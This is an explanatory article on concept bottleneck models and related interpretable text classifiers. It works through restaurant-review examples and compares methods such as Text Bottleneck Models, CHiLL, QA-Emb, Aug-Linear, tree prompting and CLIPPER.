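# Concept bottlenecks and concept-based explanations for language models

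## What a concept bottleneck is and what changes when the input is text

A concept bottleneck makes a machine-learning model compute its output from a list of properties that people have names for. An ordinary neural network turns an input, such as a restaurant review, into an output, such as a star rating, through layers of unlabelled numbers. A network with a concept bottleneck first scores the review on properties such as the food or the service, then computes the rating from those scores. People can read the scores to see what the rating is based on, and change one to see how the rating would change. Concept-based explanations, a related family of methods, leave an ordinary model unchanged and estimate how much each named property affected its output.

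Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), where they applied it to images. Earlier researchers had built models with the same structure to recognise faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks soon beat them on accuracy, and the approach came to look like it sacrificed accuracy for legibility. Koh and colleagues tested whether that was still true.

### The formula and its two losses

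Their model has two parts. The first, g, takes an input x and returns k concept scores. The second, f, takes those scores and returns the output:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The function f gets information about the input only through the k scores, hence the name "bottleneck". In one test, x was a knee x-ray, the ten concepts were clinical signs such as bone spurs, and the output was the severity of arthritis. In the other, x was a photograph of a bird, the 112 concepts were yes/no attributes such as wing colour, and the output was one of 200 species.

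Training needs examples that carry both the right answer y and a label c for every concept. It then pushes down two measures of error, or losses:

total loss = task loss(f(g(x)), y) + λ × sum over concepts j of concept loss(g_j(x), c_j)

The task loss measures the error in the final output, and the concept loss measures how far each score is from its label. λ sets the weight of the concept loss. When λ is near zero, the model is effectively an ordinary network. Its middle layer still holds k numbers, but training does little to make them match the concepts they are named after.

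Koh and colleagues compared training both parts jointly on this sum with training them separately, where g is trained only on the concepts. On the birds, joint training gave an error of 19.9%, against about 24% for separate training and 17.5% for an ordinary network. On the x-rays, every version did at least as well as the ordinary network.

However, joint training lets the concept scores drift from their labels wherever that helps the final answer. In the x-ray experiments, correcting two of the ten concepts by hand normally cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. But in a joint model with λ turned down to 0.01, the concept scores no longer meant quite what their names suggested, and replacing them with the true concept values made the predictions slightly worse.

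The part f can be any function. Koh and colleagues used a small three-layer network for the x-rays and a single weighted sum for the birds. The weighted sum, or final linear layer, is easier to read because each concept's contribution is just its score multiplied by its weight. But this readability may have a drawback. When Koh and colleagues used a linear layer in the x-ray model, correcting concepts by hand helped less than it had with the three-layer network, and they could not explain why.

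### A worked example with restaurant reviews

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset of restaurant reviews that makes a convenient test case for text. It starts from 2,299 reviews on the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers rewrote the reviews to change one aspect of the meal and keep everything else the same, which brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five people then labelled each text as positive, negative or unknown on food, service, ambiance and noise, where "unknown" means the text expresses no view. Five people also gave each text an overall rating from one to five stars. In a toy example from the paper, a review that praises the lobster and the decor but complains of a rude waiter gets four stars. When the lobster is changed to terrible, the rating drops to two.

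Suppose a bottleneck model has to decide whether this review is positive overall: "Superb lamb, but the waiter slammed the plates down and vanished." A positive aspect scores +1, a negative one −1 and an unmentioned one 0. The review, the scores and the weights below are invented for illustration.

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | +1 | 2.0 | +2.0 |
| Service | −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
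| Noise | −1 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Ambiance | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Bias (a constant) | | | +0.1 |
| Sum | | | −0.2 |

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns a sum s into a probability. For −0.2 it gives 0.45, so the model narrowly predicts that the rating is not positive. The table also shows that noise contributed −0.8 to the sum, although the review contains no complaint about noise. The scorer apparently mistook the slammed plates for one. Setting the noise score to 0 removes the −0.8, which raises the sum to 0.6 and the probability to 0.65, so correcting this one score changes the prediction to positive.

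This kind of correction changes a value inside the model but not the text or the restaurant itself. CEBaB instead edits the text and records how people's ratings change. Changing the description of the food from negative to positive raised ratings by 1.84 stars on average, compared with 0.98 for service, 0.93 for ambiance and 0.72 for noise.

The same edits show a weakness in the coding used above, which treats not mentioning a concept as exactly halfway between praising it and complaining about it. Deleting a complaint about service raised the rating by 0.91 stars on average, while deleting praise for service lowered it by only 0.53. A single weight per concept cannot represent that difference. Reviews often don't mention a concept. In CEBaB, 5,883 of the 9,463 majority labels for noise are "unknown".

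### Strict bottlenecks and side channels

The four-concept model is a strict bottleneck because the named scores alone determine the output. Two reviews with the same four scores get the same probability, even if one also describes food poisoning or an outrageous bill. The usual remedy is to add a side channel of extra units, which are computed from the input without supervised names and feed into the final step alongside the concept scores. The formula becomes ŷ = f(c, z), where z stands for the unnamed units.

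A side channel recovers accuracy but makes the explanation less clear. Suppose the unnamed units add −1.2 to the sum for the lamb review. The total falls to −1.4, and correcting the noise score now raises it only to −0.6, so the model still doesn't predict a positive rating. The four named contributions are the same as before, but a term that nobody can interpret now decides the prediction. Koh and colleagues had already pointed out another problem, that the side channel may carry information about the concept a user is trying to correct.

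*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measures how much a model relies on its side channel. The method replaces the side channel's value with one that does not depend on the input and counts how often the prediction stays the same. If it always does, the concepts determine the prediction. At the other extreme, the paper describes a model with one unnamed unit that holds the answer. Its final linear layer is perfectly readable but does not show why the model gave that answer. In the paper's experiments, leading side-channel models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels.

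A model with a linear layer can rely on its side channel even when its concepts contain all the information it needs. A linear layer cannot represent some outputs that depend on a combination of concepts, such as one that is true when exactly one of two concepts is present, so the model will use the side channel to make up for what the layer cannot compute.

### Concept leakage and faithfulness

Concept leakage occurs when a concept score carries information beyond what the concept's name describes. For example, a food score of 0.93 instead of 0.71 might partly reflect how expensive the restaurant sounded. Strict bottlenecks also leak, as do models whose concepts were trained separately from the task.

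In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images of handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. They then trained a second model to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. True labels for the two concepts would be useless for this task, since the answer is always no, and guessing would be right half the time. The second model was right 69% of the time, because a graded score records how closely an image resembles a 4, which gives a good deal of information about which other digit it is.

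Most researchers treat leakage as a defect, but *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some of it is benign. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model that leaks nothing will often be inaccurate, and with suitable training, correcting concepts by hand can still work in a leaky model. This is a reasonable argument if the aim is accurate predictions that respond to corrections, but it helps less if the aim is to trust the concept contributions as explanations.

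Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what determined the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to people, and warn that human judges can assess only plausibility. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and will therefore be wrong somewhere.

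With a final linear layer, each variable's contribution can be calculated exactly, but the explanation can still mislead if the variable's name doesn't match what it encodes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), Guide Labs' report on its own model, gives an example. Suppose a variable named "sports" also encodes gender. Its contribution would correctly predict what happens when someone changes the variable, but the name would misdescribe what they changed.

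### What counts as a concept in a text

Koh and colleagues could mostly use existing concepts. Radiologists grade arthritis by bone spurs and narrowed joints, and the bird photographs came with attribute labels. Most kinds of text have no ready-made list of concepts.

Madsen and colleagues define a concept as a variable that the model computes with, paired with a human-readable description of what the variable stands for. The description can name a subject, as broad as "politics" or as narrow as ranked-choice ballot counting, or a manner, such as sarcasm or a formal tone. Someone with the relevant expertise must be able to tell whether the concept is present in a piece of text. A variable without a description is not yet a concept, so the definition excludes designs such as *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), which learns its "concept" dimensions inside the network instead of starting from a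 named list, at least until someone works out what each dimension means.

A concept can also be written as a question. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026) represents a text by its answers to yes/no questions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. For example, a sentence reporting that exercise improves health gets a 1 for "Is it about health?" and a 0 for "Is it about politics?". This format is useful because nearly anything a person might want to know about a text, including the four CEBaB aspects, can be asked as a yes/no question.

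A concept is harder to locate in text than a bone spur is in an image. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a single token such as "terrible" is sometimes enough to indicate a concept. More often the meaning depends on the surrounding words. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) shows a sentiment score that stays neutral at the word "zero" and turns strongly positive once the text reaches "zero complaints". Recognising sarcasm may take a paragraph, and formality is a property of a whole document. A designer therefore has to decide whether to score tokens, passages or entire texts, and a label that is right for a document can be wrong for most of its sentences.

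No single list of concepts is correct, and the length can vary too. CEBaB has four concepts for restaurant reviews. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) adds others, including price, cleanliness and waiting time, and Sun and colleagues use 248 for a set of Yelp reviews. Long lists are practical because a language model can both propose the concepts and score texts against them. This spares people most of the labelling, but it makes the result depend on how well the language model reads.

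### Why a text generator is harder than a classifier

A classifier chooses among a handful of labels, while a text generator chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 100,000.

Inside an ordinary language model, the network turns the text so far into a hidden state h, a list of numbers (often several thousand) that summarises the current position and its context. The last step, the language-modelling head, is a table of weights W with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the hidden state by the row for token y gives that token's logit, a raw score that the model then converts into a probability:

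logit of y = h · W_y

The sum of −0.2 in the restaurant example was also a logit, and that model had only one. To put a strict bottleneck into a generator, one would replace the hidden state with concept scores and give every concept a weight for every token. A high food score could then raise the logits of "delicious" and "menu", and the contributions would be as easy to read as in the table above.

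A few concepts can determine only a little about the next token. Four concepts with three possible values each allow 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, so such a generator could produce at most 81 different sets of next-token probabilities, whatever the text so far. Graded scores remove that limit, but the 100,000 logits can still vary in only four independent ways. A label marking a passage as a complaint about service does not indicate that "York" is likely after "New", or whether the next verb should be singular. Sun and colleagues therefore place unnamed units beside the concept layer in their generator, so the doubts about side channels apply especially to models that write text.

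### Building concepts in and explaining afterwards

A concept bottleneck must be built into a model, whereas a post-hoc explanation is made for a model that was not designed to provide one. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) counts a design as built-in if its interpretable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. It includes models with side channels, though these lose some of the correspondence between explanation and computation.

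A common post-hoc method is the probe, a small classifier that predicts a concept from a finished model's internal activations. On the bird dataset, Koh and colleagues found that probes on an ordinary network got 9.3% of the concept labels wrong, against about 3% for the bottleneck models. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the network, not that the network uses it. It also doesn't provide a way to change that one concept and see the effect on the output.

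Post-hoc methods have a large practical advantage because they apply to models people already use, with no retraining. With text, researchers can also check these methods without looking inside the model. They can edit a review, as CEBaB's crowdworkers did, run the model on both versions, and compare the change in its output with the change the explanation predicted. Jacovi and Goldberg would test a bottleneck the same way, since they see "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still has to be verified.

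## Classifiers built on a language model's answers about each text

An existing language model can annotate the concepts for a bottleneck. Someone writes one question per concept, such as "What does the review say about the service?", and the language model answers every question for every text. A program turns the answers into numbers, and a small readable model learns to predict the label from them. In the formula ŷ = f(g(x)), g is the language model with one prompt per concept, and f, often a weighted sum, is the only part that needs training.

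Adding a concept to the vocabulary takes one new question. However, how the language model reaches each answer remains hidden, so the explanation is only as good as the answers. Most of these systems date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are now several generations old, such as GPT-3 and the first GPT-4. A current model would probably have different accuracy, both with a bottleneck and without one.

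### Text Bottleneck Models

*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) automates every step, including the choice of concepts. Its Text Bottleneck Model prompts GPT-4 to generate concepts in a loop and to score each text on one concept at a time. A linear layer then turns the scores into a label.

Each concept is a small record with six fields. Here is one that the researchers wrote as a sample for GPT-4, shortened and reworded:

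| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Build quality |
| Description | The craftsmanship, durability and construction of a product |
| Question | How well made is the product, according to the review? |
| Possible responses | Positive, negative, unclear or not mentioned |
| Response guide | For "negative": flimsy, cheap materials, bad design, breaks easily |
| Response mapping | Positive +1, negative −1, the other two 0 |

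The loop starts with an empty list of concepts and runs 30 times. Each round goes as follows:

1. A program looks for texts that the current model handles badly. For every training text, it finds the ten texts with the most similar concept scores and averages the prediction error over that group. It then takes the 20 texts with the highest averages. In the first round, when there are no concepts yet, it picks texts at random.
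2. GPT-4 receives these texts with their correct labels, a description of the dataset, three sample concepts from other tasks, and lists of the concepts that earlier rounds accepted and rejected. It writes one new concept.
3. A second prompt has GPT-4 check the concept for common faults and rewrite it if necessary. One fault is overlapping answers, such as "positive" and "somewhat positive". Another is a leading question, so "Is the product expensive?" becomes a question about how the reviewer describes the cost.
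4. GPT-4 scores the training texts on the new concept, and the program refits the linear layer with that concept included.
5. The concept stays only if the refitted model beats the old one by a set margin on 100 randomly chosen training texts.

The search in step 1 concentrates on texts that the existing concepts don't distinguish. Suppose the only concepts are "atmosphere" and "food quality". A three-star review that praises both but complains of a short menu gets the scores (+1, +1), and so does a five-star review that praises everything. The classifier therefore predicts the same rating for both reviews, whatever its weights. Given both reviews and their ratings, GPT-4 has a good chance of proposing "menu variety" as a new concept.

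The 100 texts in step 5 come from the training set, so a concept that fits chance features of those texts can pass the check. This seems to have done little harm with 250 training texts, but when Ludan and colleagues cut the training set to 50 restaurant reviews, performance on new reviews peaked at around five concepts and then fell. One of the smaller runs accepted "menu misrepresentation", a concept too specific to appear in any of the five full-size runs.

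To score texts, GPT-4 receives the concept's question, its response guide and several texts at once. For each text, it must first copy short snippets relevant to each possible answer, then write a few sentences weighing them, then choose an answer. The prompt includes a worked example in which a customer mentions "nice sturdy packaging" and some printing flaws. The example's reasoning attributes the sturdiness to the packaging and concludes that build quality is low. A program then looks up the number for the chosen answer. If GPT-4's output is malformed, the program enters 0, so a formatting failure gets the same score as a text that never mentions the concept.

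The final layer is a linear regression when the output is a number, such as a star rating, and a logistic regression when it is a category. Its weights show which concepts matter across the whole dataset, while the scores and snippets help explain the prediction for one text. The snippets make it easy to check an answer, though they don't prove that GPT-4 based its answer on them.

### What Text Bottleneck Models matched and lost to

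Ludan and colleagues tested the method on 12 datasets, in most cases with 250 texts for training and 250 for testing, because GPT-4 queries were expensive. Six datasets concern sentiment: film reviews, product reviews, two sets of restaurant reviews (one of them CEBaB), lines of poetry, and online comments with a hate-speech score. The other six cover news topics, patent categories, the purpose of citations in scientific papers, fake news, partisan news, and whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI).

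The comparison models were BERT and DeBERTa, two small language models that the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) on each task; GPT-3.5, also fine-tuned; GPT-4 with up to ten labelled examples in its prompt; and naive Bayes, a classifier that uses word counts. The table gives averages. For the three datasets with numerical outputs, it shows mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy, 3 sentiment sets | Error, 3 numerical sentiment sets | Accuracy, 6 other sets |
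|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 64.3% | 1.78 | 49.4% |
| BERT | 79.1% | 1.12 | 67.1% |
| DeBERTa | 82.5% | 0.87 | 71.8% |
| GPT-4, ten examples | 84.0% | 0.78 | 76.5% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 90.0% | 0.59 | 82.3% |
| Text Bottleneck Model | 89.6% | 0.67 | 74.5% |

The bottleneck nearly matched the best black-box model on sentiment but fell well short of it elsewhere. On fake news its accuracy was 75.5%, against 95.0% for fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and 84.6% for DeBERTa, and on patents it was 46.4%, against 60.4% for fine-tuned GPT-3.5. With 250 test texts, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about five points either way, so small gaps on single datasets are weak evidence of a real difference.

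Ludan and colleagues suspect that the design suits sentiment because a review's overall verdict splits into parts that add up. In fake news, one concept can change the meaning of another. For example, whether a claim is accurate may depend on when someone made it, and a weighted sum cannot express that dependence. Some fake-news concepts were also hard to score from the text alone because GPT-4 had no outside sources to check facts against.

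The restaurant result also varies between runs. Five runs on CEBaB had errors from 0.29 to 0.48, and the three worst had errors of 0.43, 0.48 and 0.48. The two best runs had accepted concepts such as "overall restaurant quality" and "dining experience", which nearly restate the star rating. This is label leakage. Such concepts lower the error but explain almost nothing, because the reader still doesn't know why GPT-4 judged the overall quality to be good.

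On SNLI, the readable concepts made a known flaw in the dataset visible, a benefit that accuracy doesn't measure. The dataset contains clues that let a model guess the answer without comparing the two sentences. A black-box model can exploit these clues without anyone noticing, but here they appeared in the list of concepts the loop accepted, such as "hypothesis truthfulness", which concerns only one of the sentences.

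### Expert questions about clinical notes

Concepts can also come from a person who knows the subject. *CHiLL*, by McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023), built small linear models on a language model's answers about hospital records. A radiologist on the team wrote 105 yes/no questions about chest x-ray reports, such as "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?", and the linear models used the answers to predict 12 findings. The answers came from Flan-T5, an open model that runs on a single graphics card, so a hospital could use it without sending patient records to an outside company.

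The researchers tried two ways of turning an answer into a number. One is simply 1 for yes and 0 for no. The other uses the probabilities that the language model gives to the two words:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

A score of 0.55 means a doubtful case and 0.98 a clear one. Because records are long, the program splits each into up to four pieces, asks the model the question about each piece, and keeps the highest score.

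McInerney and colleagues found that replacing graded scores with yes/no answers lowered AUROC on every task, by between 0.02 and 0.09. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They attribute the advantage of graded scores to the fact that the scores reflect the language model's uncertainty. This is plausible, but a graded score can also carry information beyond what the question covers, as Mahinpei and colleagues found with digits, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. A designer who cares most about readable scores therefore has a reason to use yes/no answers despite the lower AUROC.

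For three further tasks, the researchers used intensive care records to predict readmission within 30 days, death in hospital and the patient's diseases. They asked Flan-T5 whether the patient had each of ten common diagnoses, and checked its answers against the hospital's diagnosis codes. Linear models trained on Flan-T5's answers did about as well as models trained on the true codes, or better, except in predicting diseases, where the labels themselves came from the codes.

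The question-based classifiers still performed worse than less readable models, including BERT and a linear model on the frequencies of 30,000 words. The word model had an unusual advantage in the x-ray task, because the labels came from an automatic tool that reads the same reports, and the reports often name the finding outright. When the researchers limited the word model to 100 words, the question-based classifiers did better on all tasks. They also needed little training data. Their performance levelled off early, and with small training sets it was competitive with BERT's and sometimes better.

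A doctor could interpret some of the linear models' weights. For example, air leaking into the space around a lung can make lung tissue collapse, so signs of such a leak should raise the predicted chance of collapse, but one of these signs had a negative weight. The researchers speculate that radiologists who find something as urgent as a leak often don't report the collapse that comes with it. If so, the negative weight reflects this reporting habit.

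In another case, the model predicted fluid in the lungs and the dataset's label disagreed. The radiologist found that the largest contributions described the report accurately, reread it, and concluded that the label was wrong. A reader can check an error this way only if the answer to each question can be verified in the text. McInerney and colleagues therefore warn against questions such as "Is the patient at risk of death?" when the task is to predict death.

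### Pruning the questions and distilling the answers

Each question requires a call to the language model for every text, so dropping questions that add little saves computation. McInerney and colleagues did this after training by removing the questions with the smallest weights. Many of the 105 questions contributed something when the answers were graded scores, more than when they were yes/no, which limits how many can be removed this way.

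Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, started from a much longer list of questions. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and the individual numbers normally have no meaning on their own. In their method, QA-Emb, each number is the answer to one yes/no question. They tested it by predicting the brain activity of three people as they listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories in an fMRI scanner, which tracks activity in about 100,000 small regions of the brain.

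GPT-4 wrote 674 questions about the stories. Two smaller models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3 8B, answered all of them for the ten words before each point in time, and a linear model predicted the brain scans from the answers. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.116 with the measured brain activity. This is low, as is usual for this kind of data, but 26% higher than the correlation for an established interpretable method that describes words by how often they occur near 985 others. It was 5% higher than BERT's and 7% lower than that of the best LLaMA embedding.

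To shorten the list, Benara and colleagues used the elastic net, a form of linear regression that adds a penalty on the weights to the prediction error:

loss = prediction error + a × (sum of |w|) + b × (sum of w²)

The term with absolute values removes redundant questions by pushing their weights to zero, and a larger penalty removes more. The researchers then refitted an ordinary linear model on the remaining questions. For one listener, a model with 29 questions reached a correlation of 0.122, slightly above the 0.118 that the older method achieved with all its features.

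The 29 questions are few enough to read as a description of the whole model. The question "Does the sentence involve a description of a physical environment or setting?" had high weights in brain areas that earlier research had linked to places, and the weights were similar in the two listeners whose scans the model predicted best. Agreement with independent findings is better evidence that the questions are meaningful than prediction accuracy alone.

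A language model can also prune the list directly, since the questions are plain text. Benara and colleagues gave GPT-4 100 questions, 25 for each of four datasets, and had it select those relevant to one dataset at a time. It kept about 26 on average, and a measure of how well the answers separate the classes rose from 0.095 to 0.191. This was an easy test, since GPT-4 mostly needed to recognise the questions it had written for each dataset.

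Yes/no questions did much worse at document search. With 2,000 questions, QA-Emb scored 0.45 on a measure where 1 means that the right document always comes first. BM25, a standard word-matching method, scored 0.77, and combining it with QA-Emb raised that slightly, to 0.80. QA-Emb probably scored low partly because a search often depends on a particular name or term, and no general list of questions covers them all.

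Pruning reduces the number of calls to the language model, and distillation replaces them with a small model trained to imitate the larger one's outputs. Benara and colleagues had LLaMA-3 8B answer all 674 questions for 123,203 ten-word excerpts. They then trained RoBERTa, a model about the size of BERT, with one output for each question. The small model produces all 674 answers in a single pass instead of 674 calls.

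RoBERTa gave the same answer as the larger model 88.5% of the time on new stories. Predictions of brain activity barely changed. The correlation was 0.114 with the original answers, 0.111 with RoBERTa's yes/no answers and 0.113 with its probabilities. The researchers note that each prediction combines many questions and excerpts, so single errors tend to cancel. Errors have much less chance to cancel in a classifier that judges one document on ten concepts, and one wrong answer in nine could change many of its decisions. The 88.5% is also hard to judge without knowing how often the answer is no, which is probably most of the time for a ten-word excerpt. Ludan and colleagues also proposed distilling their scorer, but left it for future work.

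### Phrases in place of questions

Another group of methods uses the language model only during training. *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that, once trained, is a list of phrases, each with a number. To classify a text, a program adds up the numbers for the phrases that appear in the text.

Linear models over phrases are much older than language models, but they have to handle too many phrases. The 8,530 film reviews in the paper contain 93,921 different two-word phrases. In a set of financial news sentences, 91% of the three-word phrases appear only once. A model that learns a separate weight for each phrase has almost no evidence for most of them and none for phrases it has never seen.

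Singh and colleagues' method, Aug-Linear, learns far fewer weights. It feeds each phrase on its own through BERT, which turns it into an embedding φ of fixed length, and then learns one list of weights w that applies to every phrase:

sum = b + w · φ(phrase 1) + w · φ(phrase 2) + …

The contribution of a phrase is the number w · φ(phrase). After training, a program computes it once for every phrase, stores the results in a dictionary and no longer needs BERT. Because similar phrases have similar embeddings, what the model learns about one phrase also affects the values it gives to others. A model trained on phrases of up to two words could give sensible values to three-word phrases such as "not very amusing". Its values for three-word phrases had a rank correlation of 0.71 with people's ratings, compared with 0.49 for a conventional model trained directly on three-word phrases. The model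 trained on shorter phrases also learned that "not bad" is positive although "not" and "bad" are each negative.

On four datasets, Aug-Linear averaged 87.7% accuracy. The best conventional phrase and word models got about 83%, and BERT fine-tuned in the usual way got 92.9%. GPT-3, given an instruction but no examples, averaged 64.5%. It beat Aug-Linear on both sets of film reviews but did very badly on financial news and emotions. Aug-Linear's phrase embeddings came from a BERT model already fine-tuned on each dataset, so they reflect some of what BERT learned from the labels.

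A phrase is a narrower concept than "service", but its score is never in doubt, because anyone can check whether a review contains "not bad". The drawback is that people can complain without using any of the phrases that usually signal a complaint.

### Decision trees

A decision tree replaces the weighted sum with a sequence of yes/no tests, where each answer determines the next test. The training program tries every available test, keeps the one that best separates the labels, and repeats this within each of the two resulting groups. A common measure of separation is Gini impurity, which for two classes is 1 − p² − (1 − p)², where p is the share of positive texts in a group. It is 0.5 for an even mixture and 0 when all the labels agree.

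The following tree, its numbers and its questions are invented for illustration. The training set has 100 restaurant reviews, 50 of them positive, so the impurity starts at 0.5. "Does the reviewer like the food?" splits them into 60 reviews with 45 positive and 40 reviews with 5 positive. The impurities of the two groups are 0.375 and 0.219, and their average, weighted by size, is 0.31. If no other question brings the impurity lower, this one goes to the top. The finished tree looks like this:

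- **Does the reviewer like the food?**
  - No: not positive (35 of 40 training reviews)
  - Yes: **Does the reviewer complain about the staff?**
    - No: positive (36 of 40)
    - Yes: **Does the reviewer expect to come back?**
      - Yes: positive (7 of 8)
      - No: not positive (10 of 12)

For the earlier review, "Superb lamb, but the waiter slammed the plates down and vanished," the language model answers yes to the first question, which leads to the question about staff. It answers yes again, which leads to the question about coming back. Nothing in the review suggests a return visit, so the model answers no, and the review ends up in a group where 10 of 12 training reviews were not positive. The tree therefore predicts "not positive" with a probability of 83%.

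The explanation is the path the review took: good food, bad service, no sign that the customer will return. Classifying this review took three calls to the language model, and a review that complains about the food would take one. Noise and price play no part, whereas a linear model needs every score for every text. But a single wrong answer can do more damage than in a linear model, where it changes only one term of the sum. If the language model misses the complaint about the waiter, the review is classified as positive immediately, and no later question can correct the mistake.

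In *Tree Prompting*, Morris, Singh and colleagues (2023) built trees of this form, with a prompt at every branch. On 13 classification datasets, they compared the trees with a single prompt containing examples and with ensembles, which combine the answers to up to 40 prompts. With LLaMA-2 7B, the single prompt averaged 73.1% accuracy, the better ensemble 81.4% with 40 calls per text, and the tree 84.8% with an average of 6.6 calls. With GPT-J, an older model of similar size, the tree got 82.9% with 8.9 calls, and the better ensemble got 80.4%. The paper's tree results for GPT-2 XL are identical to those for GPT-2 Medium, apparently by mistake, so they can't be used as evidence.

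But most of those trees are hard to read, because the prompt at each branch is a random selection of labelled training texts and the path depends on which label the model predicts after seeing them. To get readable trees, Morris and colleagues used human-written instructions or had GPT-4 propose prompts suited to the texts at each branch. The human-written instructions were also more accurate. With GPT-2 Small and at most five calls per text on average, they reached 86.6% accuracy over four datasets, compared with 73.4% for the prompts made of examples.

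Singh and colleagues' tree method, Aug-Tree, needs no language model after training. Each test in the tree checks a text for a phrase. During training, the program picks the best phrase, such as "not good", in the usual way, and GPT-3 then lists 100 similar ones. According to the 2022 preprint of the paper, *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*, the program keeps only additions that don't make the split worse. For example, it might keep "bad", "poor" and "dull". Three PhD students rated how well the added phrases matched the originals, and their average scores were above 4 out of 5, compared with 1.3 for random pairings.

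The lamb review shows what such a tree can miss. Suppose the first test looks for "best" and related words, which include "superb" in one of Singh and colleagues' trees. The review passes. If the next test looks for "rude" and similar words, the review fails, because the customer described what the waiter did without using any such word. The tree would predict a positive review.

### Rules written by current models

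Newer work has moved towards having a language model write the readable classifier itself. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, describe CLIPPER, a system in which a language model writes short Python rules one at a time. A rule might search a message for a word pattern typical of spam. The finished classifier runs without a language model.

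In each round, the system shows the model up to 100 labelled examples, drawn so that those the existing rules handle badly appear more often. The model writes one rule, and the program tests it on the full training set. Let p be the total weight of the positive examples that the rule matches and q that of the negative ones. The rule's own weight is then

α = ½ log((p + ε) / (q + ε))

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A rule with p = 0.30 and q = 0.05 gets a weight of about 0.9. The program then gives less importance to the examples that the rule got right and more to those it got wrong, and the next round begins. To classify a new text, it adds the weights of all the rules that match to a constant, and the sign of the total gives the label. This is the same arithmetic as a final linear layer over yes/no concepts.

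Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER on five sets of messages and reviews, using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. They compared it with SLIPPER, a method from 1999 that builds its rules by statistical search. When both methods could only check which words a text contained, CLIPPER's error with 750 training texts was 16.4% and SLIPPER's was 26.0%. On a dataset published after the model's training ended, so that the model could not have memorised the answers, CLIPPER's error was 6.9% and SLIPPER's was 8.4%. The gap is much smaller there, although the dataset is also easier for SLIPPER.

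They also compared CLIPPER with RuleChef, another recent system in which a language model writes rules. The task was to sort bank customers' queries into five types. With 200 training queries, CLIPPER's error was 8.0%, while RuleChef's stayed between 35% and 40% from 100 queries on. All these comparisons are with other rule and tree learners, so they don't show how much accuracy rules lose compared with the language model's direct answers.

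Kumar and colleagues tried six language models in the same system on tabular data, and the errors were all within 1.5 points of each other, so a stronger model does not necessarily produce much better rules, at least in this design. The rules are closer to Aug-Tree's phrases than to concepts like "service", so the lamb review would probably cause the same problem.

*ClinStructor* (2025) applies questions in the style of Text Bottleneck Models to clinical notes, extracting all the relevant features in one step instead of running a loop. It criticises the loop as expensive and the tests of Text Bottleneck Models as too small, at about 250 texts. Sun and colleagues also attribute this limit to the number of GPT-4 queries. ClinStructor's complaint that the tests covered only simple tasks such as sentiment is less fair, since half of the 12 datasets were not about sentiment.

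### When each design is the better choice

The obvious alternative to these classifiers is to ask the language model for the label directly. In Ludan and colleagues' averages, the bottleneck beat GPT-4's direct answers on sentiment, but the whole advantage came from poetry, where it got 80.0% against 62.8%, and hate speech, where its error was 1.18 against 1.67. GPT-4's direct answers were better on both restaurant datasets, and the two methods were within a point of each other on film and product reviews.

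The two exceptions have unusual labels. The poetry categories include "no impact" as well as "mixed", and the hate-speech scale runs from below −1 for supportive comments to above 0.5 for hateful ones. Ten examples are probably too few to teach these conventions, but the linear layer could learn them from 250. The clinical results partly fit this explanation. Flan-T5's direct predictions were worse than the linear models' for readmission and x-ray findings, about equal for diseases, and slightly better for death in hospital.

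A direct prompt is therefore better when the label means what an ordinary reader would expect and nobody needs to see the reasons. A linear model over answers is worth the extra calls when the label follows a local convention, a few hundred labelled texts are available, and users want to check or correct individual concepts. Current models accept far longer prompts and could take all 250 examples at once, which may well have narrowed the linear model's accuracy advantage since 2023 but would not make a direct answer easier to inspect.

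The choice between a linear model and a tree depends mostly on the amount of data. Each branch of a tree is fitted only to the texts that reach it. In the invented example, the lamb review's prediction depended on 12 reviews out of 100. Morris and colleagues found that trees sometimes did worse than ensembles when training data were scarce and better as the data grew. Every kind of tree scored below the linear models in Singh and colleagues' experiments. A tree makes more sense when labelled texts are plentiful and each call is expensive, or when the concepts depend on one another, as they seem to in fake news. Ludan and colleagues mention a decision tree as a possible replacement for their linear layer.

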